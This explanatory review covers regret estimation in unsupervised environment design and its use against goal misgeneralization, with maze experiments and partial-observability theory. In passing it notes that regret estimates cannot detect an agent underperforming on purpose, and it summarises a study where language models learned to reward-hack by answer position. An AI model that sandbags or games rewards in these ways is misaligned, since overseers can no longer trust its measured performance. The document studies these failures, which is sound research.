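*Maximised Negative Advantage* (MNA), which *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* introduced in January 2026, looks for moments when the agent let a good position slip. Let Q_j be the reward collected over the next j steps plus the discounted prediction for the state the agent is then in. Looking n steps ahead, the estimate is

the largest of Q_0, Q_1, …, Q_n, minus Q_n.

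Suppose the mouse's predicted return is 0.5 at the start, rises to 0.8 at a junction, and falls to 0.3 after a wrong turn. Ignoring discounting, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. In a deterministic maze, the mouse could always walk to the junction again, so if the prediction there is correct, the best policy must earn at least 0.8. The full score averages over all starting steps and over different values of n.

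The comparator here is the agent's own policy, starting from the most promising point on its path. If the value function is too optimistic, an unsolvable level can look promising and get a high score. MNA therefore sets the score to zero for any level with a success rate of 0%.

The choice of score made a large difference on test mazes that require the key. The success rates below are averages over eight hand-designed mazes.

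| Algorithm | PVL | MaxMC | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR | 3% | 29% | 84% |
| ACCEL | 45% | 72% | 90% |

Training on random levels achieved 52%, so PLR with either of the older scores did worse than no selection. Sampling For Learnability achieved 68%. But the ranking was different in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. There ACCEL solved 51% of test levels with MaxMC and 21% with MNA, while PLR solved 36% with either score. The paper suggests that MaxMC may be the better score when difficult levels make up a larger share of those the agent has solved at least once.

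Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, start from an equation that splits regret into an error in the predicted value, a gap in immediate reward and a gap in future value. The future gap depends partly on how well one can predict what the environment will do next. They therefore train a network to predict the next observation and use

estimated regret = PVL + α × average prediction error,

where α is a weight. There is still no separate comparator. The added term raises the priority of levels whose dynamics the network finds hard to predict. To choose levels, TRACED also adds a term called Co-Learnability, the average fall in the estimated difficulty of the levels replayed after the agent trains on a given level.

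After the same number of policy updates, TRACED's average success rate in test mazes was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and TRACED took about 6% more computing time. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from estimating regret better. In one set of ablations on mazes, the full method solved 70%, the version without prediction error 60%, and the version without Co-Learnability 50%. On a simulated two-legged walker, prediction error contributed more than Co-Learnability. Each comparison used only five training runs. Raising α, the weight on prediction error, to 100 cut the success rate in mazes to 7%, so prediction error by itself is no substitute for regret.

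It may also fail to expose a proxy goal. The corner-seeking mouse moves through the test maze the same way it moves through any other, so a network that has learned how mazes work should predict its path well, unless the cheese's unusual position alone makes the prediction worse.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, give up estimating what an optimal policy would earn. Their method, published in May 2026, makes a trial update to the policy on a level, measures how far the parameters moved, and uses this as the score. The reasoning takes two steps. For a small update, the gain in return is approximately the gradient of the return multiplied by the change in the parameters. In plain gradient ascent, the change is the gradient times the step size α. Therefore

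gain ≈ (squared length of the parameter change) / α.

If the parameters move by 0.02 with a step size of 0.01, the predicted gain is 0.02²/0.01 = 0.04. This gain can be read as a form of regret in which the comparator is the agent itself one update later. Estimating it requires no further attempts at the level after the trial update, but the derivation is only approximate for the more complicated updates used in practice, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

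On 12 hand-designed mazes, PACE had a mean success rate of 96.4% over the middle half of the results, compared with 80.8% for PLR, the next best method. The ordinary means were 82.8% and 70.1%. PACE's settings were chosen using the same 12 mazes, which probably inflates its results. PACE also came first in the survival game Craftax, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the paper's text reports 0.694 against 0.618 for the runner-up, while a table reports 0.750 against 0.603 and names a different runner-up.

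All these comparisons measure how well the trained agents perform, which is only indirect evidence of how accurate the estimates are. A score can produce a useful curriculum without being close to regret, as learnability does. To expose goal misgeneralization, the score only has to be high in the rare levels where a competent agent pursues the wrong goal.

### An agent that sets its own standard

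Suppose the mouse has never reached the cheese in the test maze, and its value function predicts zero return there. The true regret is 0.98.

| Method | What stands in for the comparator | Score in the test maze |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | The shortest path | 0.98 |
| Specialist trained on this maze | A fresh agent | Up to 0.98, or 0 if it never finds the cheese |
| PAIRED | An antagonist trained on the same mazes | 0 if the antagonist also runs to the corner |
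| MaxMC and max-latest | The agent's best return so far | 0 |
| PVL | The agent when it beats its own predictions | 0 |
| Learnability | Nothing | 0 |
| MNA | The most promising point on the agent's path | 0 |
| TRACED | The same as PVL, plus prediction error | Prediction error only |
| PACE | The agent after one more update | About 0, since there is no reward to learn from |

The estimates are hardly better if the value function still predicts cheese in the corner. MaxMC then subtracts a positive prediction from a best return of 0, which ranks the maze below the ones the mouse has mastered. PVL discards the negative advantage that results when the corner turns out to be empty. MNA's formula does respond to the sharp drop in the prediction at that point, but the rule for unsolved levels then resets the score to zero.

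If the mouse reaches the cheese by chance just once, after 50 steps, its best return is 0.95, and the best-so-far estimate of regret is nearly right. With a discount of 0.9, the same visit would be worth only 0.005, compared with the oracle's 0.12. The estimate therefore depends heavily on exploration, which tends to fade as training makes the policy more deterministic. Lucky visits early in training don't help much later, because the program keeps a separate record for each level and a newly generated maze starts without one.

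These comparators are flawed because they come from the agent's own record, or from a twin that learned from the same levels, so they are likely to fall short wherever the agent does. If an agent always earns 0.5 in levels where 0.98 is possible, its best return so far is 0.5, and the max-latest estimate of regret is zero in all of them. The estimate would be the same whether the agent fell short because of a proxy goal, a network that is too small or a lack of exploration, or because it underperformed on purpose.

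Independence from the agent being trained matters most in a comparator, which can otherwise be quite weak. A simple script that follows the walls and takes 200 steps to reach the cheese earns 0.999²⁰⁰, or 0.82. That is well below the optimum, but comparing the corner-seeking mouse with this script gives an estimated regret of 0.82. Comparing it with a highly trained agent that shares its habit gives an estimate of 0.

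### Telling unsolved levels from unsolvable ones

When an agent has never solved a level, we can't tell from its record whether the level is impossible or the agent is failing at a solvable one. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) addresses this ambiguity in control problems where the only aim is to stay out of unsafe states. For example, a car should avoid a collision in any weather and from any starting speed, but at high speed on ice a collision may be unavoidable.

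The agent gets −1 if it enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The oracle's return therefore depends only on whether the level is feasible. It is 0 if some policy can stay safe and −1 if none can. If the agent crashes in a feasible level, its true regret is 0 − (−1) = 1. But if an antagonist crashes there too, the estimated regret is −1 − (−1) = 0, the same as on the infeasible patch of ice. The adversary then gets no reward for choosing the level again, and both agents keep crashing in it.

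Feasibility-Guided Exploration replaces the antagonist with a classifier that predicts which levels are feasible. In a deterministic environment, one safe run proves that a level is feasible, but a crash does not prove that it is infeasible, because the current policy may be bad. The method therefore keeps an archive of every level that any version of the agent has survived. It trains the classifier on a mixture of archived levels, which are always labelled feasible, and recent attempts, which are labelled by their outcome.

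Let α be the share of the mixture that comes from the archive, a the frequency of a given level in the archive, b its frequency in recent attempts, and s the current policy's chance of staying safe there. A perfectly trained classifier would give the level a feasibility of

[αa + (1 − α)sb] / [αa + (1 − α)b].

If the agent survived a level long ago but now always fails it, with a equal to b and α at 0.8, the formula gives 0.8, so the old success outweighs the recent failures. For an infeasible level, a and s are both zero, so the formula correctly gives zero.

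The result is also zero for a feasible level that the agent has never survived. The classifier gives no more information about such levels than MaxMC does. MaxMC and learnability give them a low priority, whereas Feasibility-Guided Exploration samples levels that the classifier labels infeasible and trains the agent on them. Some of this training is wasted on impossible levels, but whenever the agent survives a sampled level, the program adds it to the archive and the classifier's estimate of the feasible set expands. The program also retrains the agent on levels that it estimates to be feasible and that the current policy handles badly.

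In the hard cases of a simulated hopping robot task, the robot started near a small gap between two platforms and had to recover before falling in. Once the agent had learned to stay safe on flat ground, the classifier marked that region as feasible and exploration moved elsewhere, until about a third of training samples were at the gap. PAIRED, FARR, ACCEL and Sampling For Learnability didn't concentrate on the gap as effectively, which So and colleagues attribute largely to errors in approximating regret. In a driving task, their method learned to overtake through a tight gap in a rare situation where another method's car crashed.

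Across the tasks, the method covered over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than the best existing method. In the driving task, removing the exploration of supposedly infeasible levels significantly reduced coverage. Removing the rehearsal reduced coverage less but made training unstable.

The evaluation also needed a comparator, since nobody knew exactly which conditions were feasible. For this, So and colleagues counted a condition as feasible if any of the tested methods could make it safe. This is again a best-so-far record, but it pools results from agents with different training, so they are less likely to all fail on the same feasible condition. The count still omits any condition that no method made safe, even if it was feasible.

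The approach depends on the environment being deterministic, because a single safe run may be luck if chance affects the outcome. It also works best when the outcome is either success or failure. A classifier could show that the mouse can reach the cheese, but not whether the best route takes 20 steps or 200. It would therefore detect a mouse that ignores the cheese but miss one that always visits the corner first.

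## Experiments on goal misgeneralization with exact and estimated comparators

To find out how much harm a poor estimate does, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with two comparators, the exact solver and the agent's best return so far in the level, and kept the rest of the training the same. A consistent difference between the resulting agents must therefore come from the comparator.

### Three mazes with a built-in proxy

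All three worlds are mazes on a 13 × 13 grid, where each free square becomes a wall with 25% probability. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, the discount is 0.999 per step, and the agent sees the whole maze.

| World | True reward | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 for the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
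| Cheese on a dish | 1 for the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | 1 for each chest opened | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the dish world, the episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish, so a mouse that goes to the dish first gets no cheese. The agent's input is a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of object is. The researchers gave the dish six identical grids and the cheese only one, which makes the dish easier to learn.

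In the third environment, each key opens one chest and is then used up. When keys are scarce, an agent that collects every key does nearly as well as one that aims only to open chests. With ten keys and three chests, at least seven keys are useless, and an agent that gathers them anyway reaches the chests late or never. The division into ordinary and distinguishing levels is only approximate here, since a spare key may lie on the way to a chest.

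Lauro Langosco and colleagues built the original versions of these worlds in 2022 and trained agents in them without distinguishing levels. In another game, they found that including 2% distinguishing levels in training was enough to prevent goal misgeneralization, but they didn't try smaller shares. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

The experiments compared three ways of choosing levels. Domain randomization, the ordinary method, draws levels at random from the mix and uses no comparator. The other two were the robust version of prioritized level replay (PLR) and ACCEL, each tested separately with the exact and the estimated comparator. ACCEL made twelve random edits to a level at a time. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

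Each agent trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in keys and chests, counting only the steps used to update the policy. PLR and ACCEL took extra steps to score levels, so each run in the cheese worlds lasted about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

### How rare the telling levels could be

Each trained agent was tested on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. Agents trained with domain randomization misgeneralized in the corner world and in keys and chests unless at least about 10% of their training levels were distinguishing. In the dish world, about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

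In the corner world, every regret-based method generalized correctly at a 1% share, and some also did at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact solver was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

That last result is striking because the generator supplied so few distinguishing levels. If domain randomization draws one new level for every 128 steps of practice, it draws about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps. If 0.001% of them are distinguishing, that is only about 16 levels. ACCEL draws about as many new levels, but it can keep the 16 distinguishing ones, replay them, and fill its buffer with copies with different walls. PLR draws roughly twice as many new levels, because it does two rounds of scoring for every round of training, but it can only replay the levels it finds.

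The rarity of distinguishing levels mattered in the experiments, although in theory minimax regret works however rare they are. This is because an adversary can't replay or copy a level it has never encountered. As these levels became rarer, the adversaries played them less often, and all the methods except ACCEL with the exact solver eventually misgeneralized. PLR with the best-so-far comparator was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods.

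Still, the best-so-far comparator did better in the cheese worlds than one might expect of a method that gives zero regret in any maze where the agent has never succeeded. The small mazes probably helped, since an untrained mouse moves almost at random and has a fair chance of reaching the cheese within 128 steps. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner may also run into the cheese on some routes.

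### Checking that the agents had the wrong goal

An agent that earns low returns in distinguishing levels may simply be bad at mazes. Goal misgeneralization requires competence, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran two further checks. In the cheese worlds, agents trained with domain randomization or any of the regret-based methods earned high returns in ordinary levels, whatever the training mix. The same was true in keys and chests, except for agents trained only on distinguishing levels, which had never seen a level with few keys.

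They then scored the agents on the proxy goal, which they had never used as a reward in training. Agents that missed the cheese tended to reach the corner or the dish instead. In keys and chests, the researchers counted the keys the agent was carrying. Since a distinguishing level has only three chests, carrying more than three keys suggests that the agent values keys too highly. These checks make it hard to attribute the failures to general incompetence, but they don't settle how bad a failure has to be to count as goal misgeneralization. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' semi-formal definition requires low true reward without formally defining "low".

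An agent can also do well on average and still fail in particular cases. The researchers tested one agent from each training setup in the corner world, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and moving the cheese through all 122 available positions. Agents trained with stronger methods or more distinguishing levels handled more of the positions, but some still had blind spots (positions where the mouse did badly), which a true minimax regret policy would not have.

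Two more experiments test whether the comparison was unfair to domain randomization. In the dish world, the researchers extended its training to 1.5 billion steps. At a share of 0.1%, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing after the first 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. This fits the theorem about average return, if longer training means a smaller tolerance ε. The regret-based methods' extra scoring attempts therefore can't account for all of their advantage, at least in this world.

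Using six grids for the dish mattered more. With one grid, as for the cheese, all methods were somewhat robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. Adding grids made domain randomization much more likely to misgeneralize but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The adversaries amplified distinguishing levels by about the same factor regardless of the number of grids, as one would expect if regret depends on what the agent does and not on why. So the 1% threshold for domain randomization depends on how the dish is drawn, and I wouldn't assume it holds for any other task.

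### When a better search made things worse

The comparator made the most difference in keys and chests. ACCEL was the most robust method there when it used the exact solver as its comparator, but when it used the best return so far, it did worse than domain randomization, which has no comparator.

The reason is that the agent's best return so far is too low in the distinguishing levels. To earn a high return there, the agent must find all three chests among the ten keys, which it seldom does by chance. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that an agent has opened at most three chests in some ordinary level and now averages 2.5. Both comparators give a regret of 0.5. In a distinguishing level, the same agent spends its time collecting keys, opens one chest, and has never opened more. The exact solver finds that three are possible, so the regret is 2. The best return so far is 1, so the estimated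 regret is 0, and the adversary would choose the ordinary level.

This was the only case where the adversaries did not play distinguishing levels more often than the generator supplied them. The bias hurt ACCEL more than PLR, apparently because ACCEL is more flexible. An adversary that copies high-scoring levels also copies ordinary levels whose regret is overestimated, and these can multiply and crowd out the rest. Domain randomization still plays distinguishing levels at the rate the generator supplies them.

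The exact solver avoids this problem but can require a lot of computation. In the cheese worlds, it only has to find a shortest path. In keys and chests, it has to decide which keys and chests to collect and in what order, since a short detour for a second key is sometimes worthwhile. With three keys and ten chests, there are 3! orders for the keys, 10 × 9 × 8 ordered choices of chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest. The solver tries all 21,600 resulting sequences. With five keys, there would be about 152 million.

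### Changing what the adversary can reach

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits preserved a level's type. An appendix compares three alternatives. In one, the last of the twelve edits resets the type at random, in the same proportions as the training mix. If 1% of the mix is distinguishing, an edited copy of a distinguishing level has only a 1% chance of being distinguishing. This version was less robust than the original. Another version gives each edit a one-in-twelve chance of resetting the type, so about 35% of copies are never reset. Its performance was between those of the other two versions, except in keys and chests with the best-so-far comparator, where it did as badly as the original.

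The last version can place the cheese anywhere, or randomly choose whether keys or chests are scarce. Under both comparators, it filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even when the training mix contained none, and it could then prevent goal misgeneralization. This is encouraging because designers don't need to know that the corner is a proxy, as long as their editing tools can move the cheese.

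The researchers also restricted the distinguishing levels to those with cheese in a small square around the corner, then tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the square. The regret-based methods amplified the restricted levels and in some cases learned to find cheese across the whole maze, although the minimax regret guarantee doesn't extend to positions outside the training set.

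The maximin adversaries, which select levels for low return, produced poor agents in both keys and chests and the corner world. In the corner world, walls cut off the cheese in only about 7% of newly generated distinguishing mazes, but unsolvable mazes made up about half of the maximin adversaries' buffers even when distinguishing levels were most common. The regret-based adversaries quickly dropped unsolvable mazes.

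### From grid worlds to other agents

These results are good evidence that the choice of comparator can determine whether regret-based training works, but the setting is favourable. The mazes are small and deterministic, and the agent sees everything the solver sees, so all regret is avoidable. The reward is correct in every level, even the unusual ones. The researchers used the proxy goal to build the two generators and to decide where to test, although the training algorithms don't use it. A developer who doesn't suspect the proxy couldn't measure the share of levels that distinguish it from the true goal, or tell that an agent had been tested only on levels where the two goals agree. The most robust method also relies on a solver, which realistic tasks lack. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* reports that the usual estimates get worse at identifying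 challenging levels as environments grow, which suggests that the gap between the two comparators would widen outside small mazes.

No replication of the comparison seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest extension is *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), which used the same network in a simpler corner world without inner walls. This world has only 14,520 states, so the researchers could compute regret exactly. They trained the agent for average return with a basic policy-gradient method and used regret to track its progress.

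When the cheese was placed at random in 40% to 70% of levels and in the corner in the rest, the agents usually learned in stages. They first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Many then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if it lay on the way, so stopping training at this stage would have produced a corner-seeking agent. Later, they quite abruptly started going straight to the cheese.

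Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity, which they measure by how sharply regret changes around the network's current parameters. In their idealised model of learning, a simple policy with higher regret wins until the number of training episodes n satisfies

n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret).

Their complexity estimates averaged about 126 for the corner-seeking stage and 329 for the final one, a difference of roughly 200. If the corner-seeking policy has 0.1 more regret on average, the switch comes at about 20,000 episodes. If distinguishing levels are ten times rarer, the difference in regret is 0.01, and the switch comes at about 250,000. These figures are only illustrative because the model is loosely linked to actual training. But they suggest why an adversary might help. Playing distinguishing levels more often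 increases the simple policy's average regret, which should bring the switch sooner, though nobody has tested this.

It may also matter how early the adversary finds the distinguishing levels. When Brown and Young trained agents in two stages on goals that shared a feature, such as a colour, the agents valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have without the overlap. An agent that sees the distinguishing levels late in training might similarly undervalue the feature that sets the intended goal apart.

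Regret-based selection has been applied to language models, though for a different purpose. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal et al., 2024) uses regret-based signals to choose and create training prompts that make a better curriculum. Work on proxy goals in language models has used other remedies. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents on questions containing cues that coincided with a tool, such as web search, but did not affect whether the agent needed it. The cues raised needless tool use by up to 39%, and only in agents that had already learned to use the tool reliably. Rewarding agents according to another model's judgement of whether each call was necessary largely removed the habit. Regret would reveal such a habit only if a needless call lowered the agent's reward.

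*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer parallel to the corner world. Models were rewarded for answering multiple-choice questions correctly, but in training the right answer was confounded with its position in the list, and the models learned to follow the position. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the shift unevenly. The experimenters knew about the confound and could supply questions that separated the right answer from its position. A regret-seeking adversary would have to find such questions, using a comparator that doesn't share the model's preference for a position.

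## When the comparator knows more than the agent

In the cheese mazes, the agent saw the whole map, so a single policy could match the comparator in every level. Many agents see less. If the comparator acts on a fact the agent can't observe, some regret remains whatever the agent learns. Researchers call this irreducible regret. An adversary that looks for high regret can keep choosing levels with irreducible regret throughout training.

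### The dark junction

An agent must turn left or right at a junction. The reward is on the left in level L and on the right in level R, but the agent can't tell which level it is in. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong turn earns 0. If the agent turns left with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in L and p in R. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only when p = 0.5.

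Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat such cases in an appendix. They consider only policies that rely on what the agent can observe, and the comparator for each level is the best of these policies for that level. In L, it is the policy that always turns left. The agent could follow that policy too, but it doesn't know that it is in L. For any mix of levels, they prove that

average regret = (best average return open to the agent − agent's average return) + irreducible regret,

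where irreducible regret is the lowest average regret that any one observation-based policy achieves on the mix. The proof is a cancellation. Average regret and irreducible regret both contain the comparator's average return, which drops out when one subtracts one from the other. If L and R are equally likely, an agent that always turns left has a regret of 0 in L and 1 in R, which averages 0.5. Every policy has an average return of 0.5 on this mix, so the term in brackets is zero and the whole 0.5 is irreducible.

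This depends on what the designer counts as a level. Suppose the designer treats L and R as one level, in which a hidden coin toss places the reward at the start of each episode. The best observation-based policy for that level earns 0.5 and the agent also earns 0.5, so the regret is zero. The agent's problem is unchanged, but the comparator can no longer depend on how the coin landed.

Hidden facts also do no harm unless they change which action is best. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, give an exact formula for a choice between two actions. Let δ be the cost of one action minus the cost of the other, and let E stand for the average over the hidden facts, given what the agent has observed. Then

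irreducible regret = ½ (E|δ| − |E δ|).

At the junction, δ is −1 in L and 1 in R. If the levels are equally likely, the formula gives ½(1 − 0) = 0.5. If L comes up 90% of the time, it gives ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.1. If turning left were best in both levels, δ would always have the same sign and the formula would give zero, no matter what else the agent didn't know. An adversary that sets the proportions would make L and R equally likely, because that leaves the agent with the most irreducible regret.

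### A habit the adversary never tests

A third level is well lit, so the agent recognises it at once. The best return there is 1, but the agent has a misaligned habit, such as visiting a corner first, that lowers its return by 0.4. At the junction, the agent takes each branch with probability 1/2.

This agent's regret is 0.5 in L, 0.5 in R and 0.4 in the lit level. No policy can have a worst-case regret below 0.5, so the agent is minimax optimal. Dropping the habit would reduce its regret in the lit level to zero but leave its worst case at 0.5, so the minimax rule ranks the two policies equally. Regret is higher in L and R than in the lit level, so the adversary never selects the lit level and the agent never practises there. The adversary would start testing the habit only if the habit caused more than 0.5 regret there. All these regrets are exact, so a better estimator wouldn't help.

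Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out how much this weakens their guarantee. In a fully observed environment, the average return lost in deployment is at most the tolerance ε. Here the limit is ε + g, where g, the irreducible regret gap, is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the irreducible regret of the deployment mix. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0.5 in the example, and the table uses ε = 0.02.

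| Levels in deployment | Irreducible regret | Gap g | Guaranteed limit on the shortfall | Actual shortfall with the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and R equally | 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Half lit, a quarter each L and R | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| Lit only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.4 |
| L only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.5 |

The guarantee is weakest when deployment is less ambiguous than the most ambiguous training levels. In the lit level, an agent could achieve zero regret, but the bound allows it to lose half the available return, solely because the training set also contains a dark junction. One such pair of levels is enough to loosen the bound for every other level. In the last row, the agent loses 0.5 because it still tosses a coin in a deployment where turning left is always right, and the habit does not contribute to this loss.

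### Settling the worst levels first

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem regret stagnation. They propose a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, and an algorithm for it called ReMiDi, which works in rounds:

1. Train the agent against a regret-seeking adversary until neither can improve.
2. Note which levels the adversary uses, and freeze the agent's behaviour in every history of observations and actions that could arise in them.
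3. Remove those levels from the adversary's options and train on the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only in histories that are not frozen.
4. Repeat until the adversaries have used every level.

In the example, the first round fixes the agent's behaviour at the junction as a coin toss. The lit level looks different from the others at the first step, so the agent can still change its behaviour there. The adversary can now choose only the lit level, where the habit causes a regret of 0.4, and the agent learns to drop the habit. The final regrets are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

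Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves regret unchanged on the earlier levels and never raises the largest regret on the remaining ones, so the policy stays minimax optimal. A later round can improve the policy more if the remaining levels start to look different from the earlier ones sooner. If the third level also began at the dark junction and the light came on only after the turn, the agent would have to toss its coin there too.

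Minimax regret can go badly wrong if it is applied afresh at each point in an episode, against an oracle that starts from that point. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, an agent sees a signal that identifies its level correctly 99% of the time, then bets $100 on which of two levels it is in. If it trusts the signal, it wins $98 on average, which is $2 less than an oracle. But if it applies minimax regret only after seeing the signal, it tosses a coin, because both levels are still possible and the rule does not depend on how likely each one is. It then wins nothing on average and has a regret of $100. ReMiDi avoids this because it never revises behaviour in histories that earlier rounds have settled.

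The ReMiDi experiments compared it with robust prioritized level replay (PLR), using exact regret to score levels in both. The clearest experiment used a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. In some levels the agent can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. In the rest the answer is hidden, and the rewards and penalties are ten times larger. Guessing at random when the answer is hidden gives an average return of about −9.7, compared with the oracle's 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2. PLR therefore trained its agent almost entirely on levels where the answer was hidden. Both agents found the hidden lever about one time in 64, the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's agent always pulled the correct lever, while PLR's agent failed because it had hardly ever trained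 on such levels.

The result in mazes was similar. When the adversary could choose between ordinary mazes and T-shaped ones with a hidden goal, PLR trained almost exclusively on the T-shaped ones, and its agent did poorly in ordinary mazes. In another version, the adversary could blindfold the agent, and PLR trained it blindfolded nearly all the time. That agent still solved many test mazes, though fewer than ReMiDi's agent did.

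The researchers also trained simulated robots on two kinds of level. In one, the robot had to walk forward while something disturbed its movements. In the other, it had to take a particular action but had no way of knowing which. They then tested the robots on undisturbed walking.

| Robot | PLR | Lowest-return adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
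| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues designed the tasks to have high irreducible regret. They say stagnation hasn't been a major problem in most existing benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well in every level and partly because the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate. They expect stagnation to matter more as estimates improve and environments grow. The experiments measured performance, not goals. They show that ReMiDi returns neglected levels to training, but not that it removes a proxy goal.

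ReMiDi has to check whether a history could have arisen in the levels from earlier rounds. The researchers could compute this exactly in their environments, but in a realistic one the program would probably have to learn it. The proofs also assume a finite set of levels and full convergence in every round, and there could be as many rounds as levels. In practice, the researchers trained for a fixed time per round and used only a few rounds, such as four.

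Replacing regret with the learnability score wouldn't solve the problem either. An agent that tosses a coin at the junction succeeds half the time, which gives the highest possible score, although the agent has nothing left to learn there.

### An oracle that knows only the odds

Another option is to give the comparator less information. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, compare an oracle that knows the environment with one that knows only the prior, meaning the probability of each environment. The oracle that knows the prior follows the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest average return under those probabilities. For any agent,

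average regret against the oracle that knows the environment = regret against the oracle that knows the prior + average regret of the Bayes-optimal policy.

The last term is again the irreducible regret, so it doesn't count toward the regret of an agent measured against the oracle that knows only the prior.

A cautious agent's regret differs greatly between the two oracles. Suppose an agent can cross a river by a bridge or take a detour. The bridge is weak one time in ten, and the agent can't tell when it is. Crossing earns 1 if the bridge is sound and −10 if it is weak. The detour earns 0.6 either way.

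| Behaviour | Regret if the bridge is sound | Regret if it is weak | Average regret | Regret against the oracle that knows only the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 10.6 | 1.06 | 0.7 |

An oracle that knows the state of the bridge crosses whenever it is sound, so in nine levels out of ten the careful agent has a regret of 0.4 and the reckless agent has none. The detour still has lower regret on average, so training on levels in their true proportions would teach the agent to take it. But anyone who audited a handful of levels would probably see only sound bridges and conclude that the careful agent was worse.

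Gathering information incurs regret in the same way. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, give an example that is essentially the dark junction with one more option. The agent can listen first, which reduces its reward by 0.1 and reveals which way to go. Listening and then choosing correctly earns 0.9, the best an uninformed agent can do. The oracle that knows the level never needs to listen, so it earns 1 and the agent has a regret of 0.1 in every such level. The oracle that knows only the odds would listen too, so the agent has no regret against it.

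A regret of 0.1 for listening doesn't by itself discourage the agent from listening, since guessing has a regret of 0.5. But it gives an adversary a reason to keep returning to these levels while a habit with a regret of 0.08 elsewhere goes untested. An audit that tolerated a regret of only 0.05 would also fail the best possible agent.

Training does more damage when it pushes the agent to copy the comparator's actions than when it pushes the agent to match the comparator's return. Li and colleagues point out that a student copying the informed teacher never sees the teacher listen, so the student learns to guess and earns 0.5. They propose training both together and repeatedly adjusting the teacher towards behaviour the student can imitate.

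Language models show this effect on a larger scale. In self-distillation, a copy of a model that sees the solution to a problem acts as teacher, and a copy without the solution learns to match its word choices. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait" and "perhaps" in a model's answers to 100 mathematics problems. The model used 182.5 of these words per answer when it worked unaided and 8.8 when it had the full solution. They then trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems, fell from 54.8 to 20.2 when those answers had been written with the solution in view, but only to 51.0 when they had been written unaided. Wrong examples are unlikely to explain the drop, since both sets of answers were correct. The answers written with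 the solution were also shorter, averaging about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) compared with 12,000 for the others, so the model may have lost other useful working along with the expressions of doubt.

The problem remains when the teacher is a stronger model. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), a small model improved by learning from a larger one, but less so when the larger model had the reference solution. The effect also depends on the subject. Kim and colleagues note that self-distillation quickly raised scores in chemistry while making answers shorter. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) similarly suggests that moving towards an informed teacher can help on tasks that mostly require knowledge but may hurt on tasks where the model has to explore and correct itself.

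An oracle that knows only the odds would be a fairer standard in all these cases, but someone has to supply the odds. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if an adversary can choose them, the worst-case regret is the same as against an oracle that knows the environment. This is because the adversary can put all the probability on one environment, and an oracle that knows the odds then knows the environment. They also show that when environments call for different policies, regret against the Bayes-optimal policy may leave the agent and the adversary with no stable solution. For example, if the adversary announces that L and R are equally likely, a coin toss has no regret, but once the agent commits to it, the adversary can switch to L alone and produce a regret of 0.5.

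In experiments with two-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown success rates, the Bayes-optimal agent's regret tended to be highest when the prior made the options look alike and gave little information about either. This suggests that an adversary seeking high regret would favor such priors.

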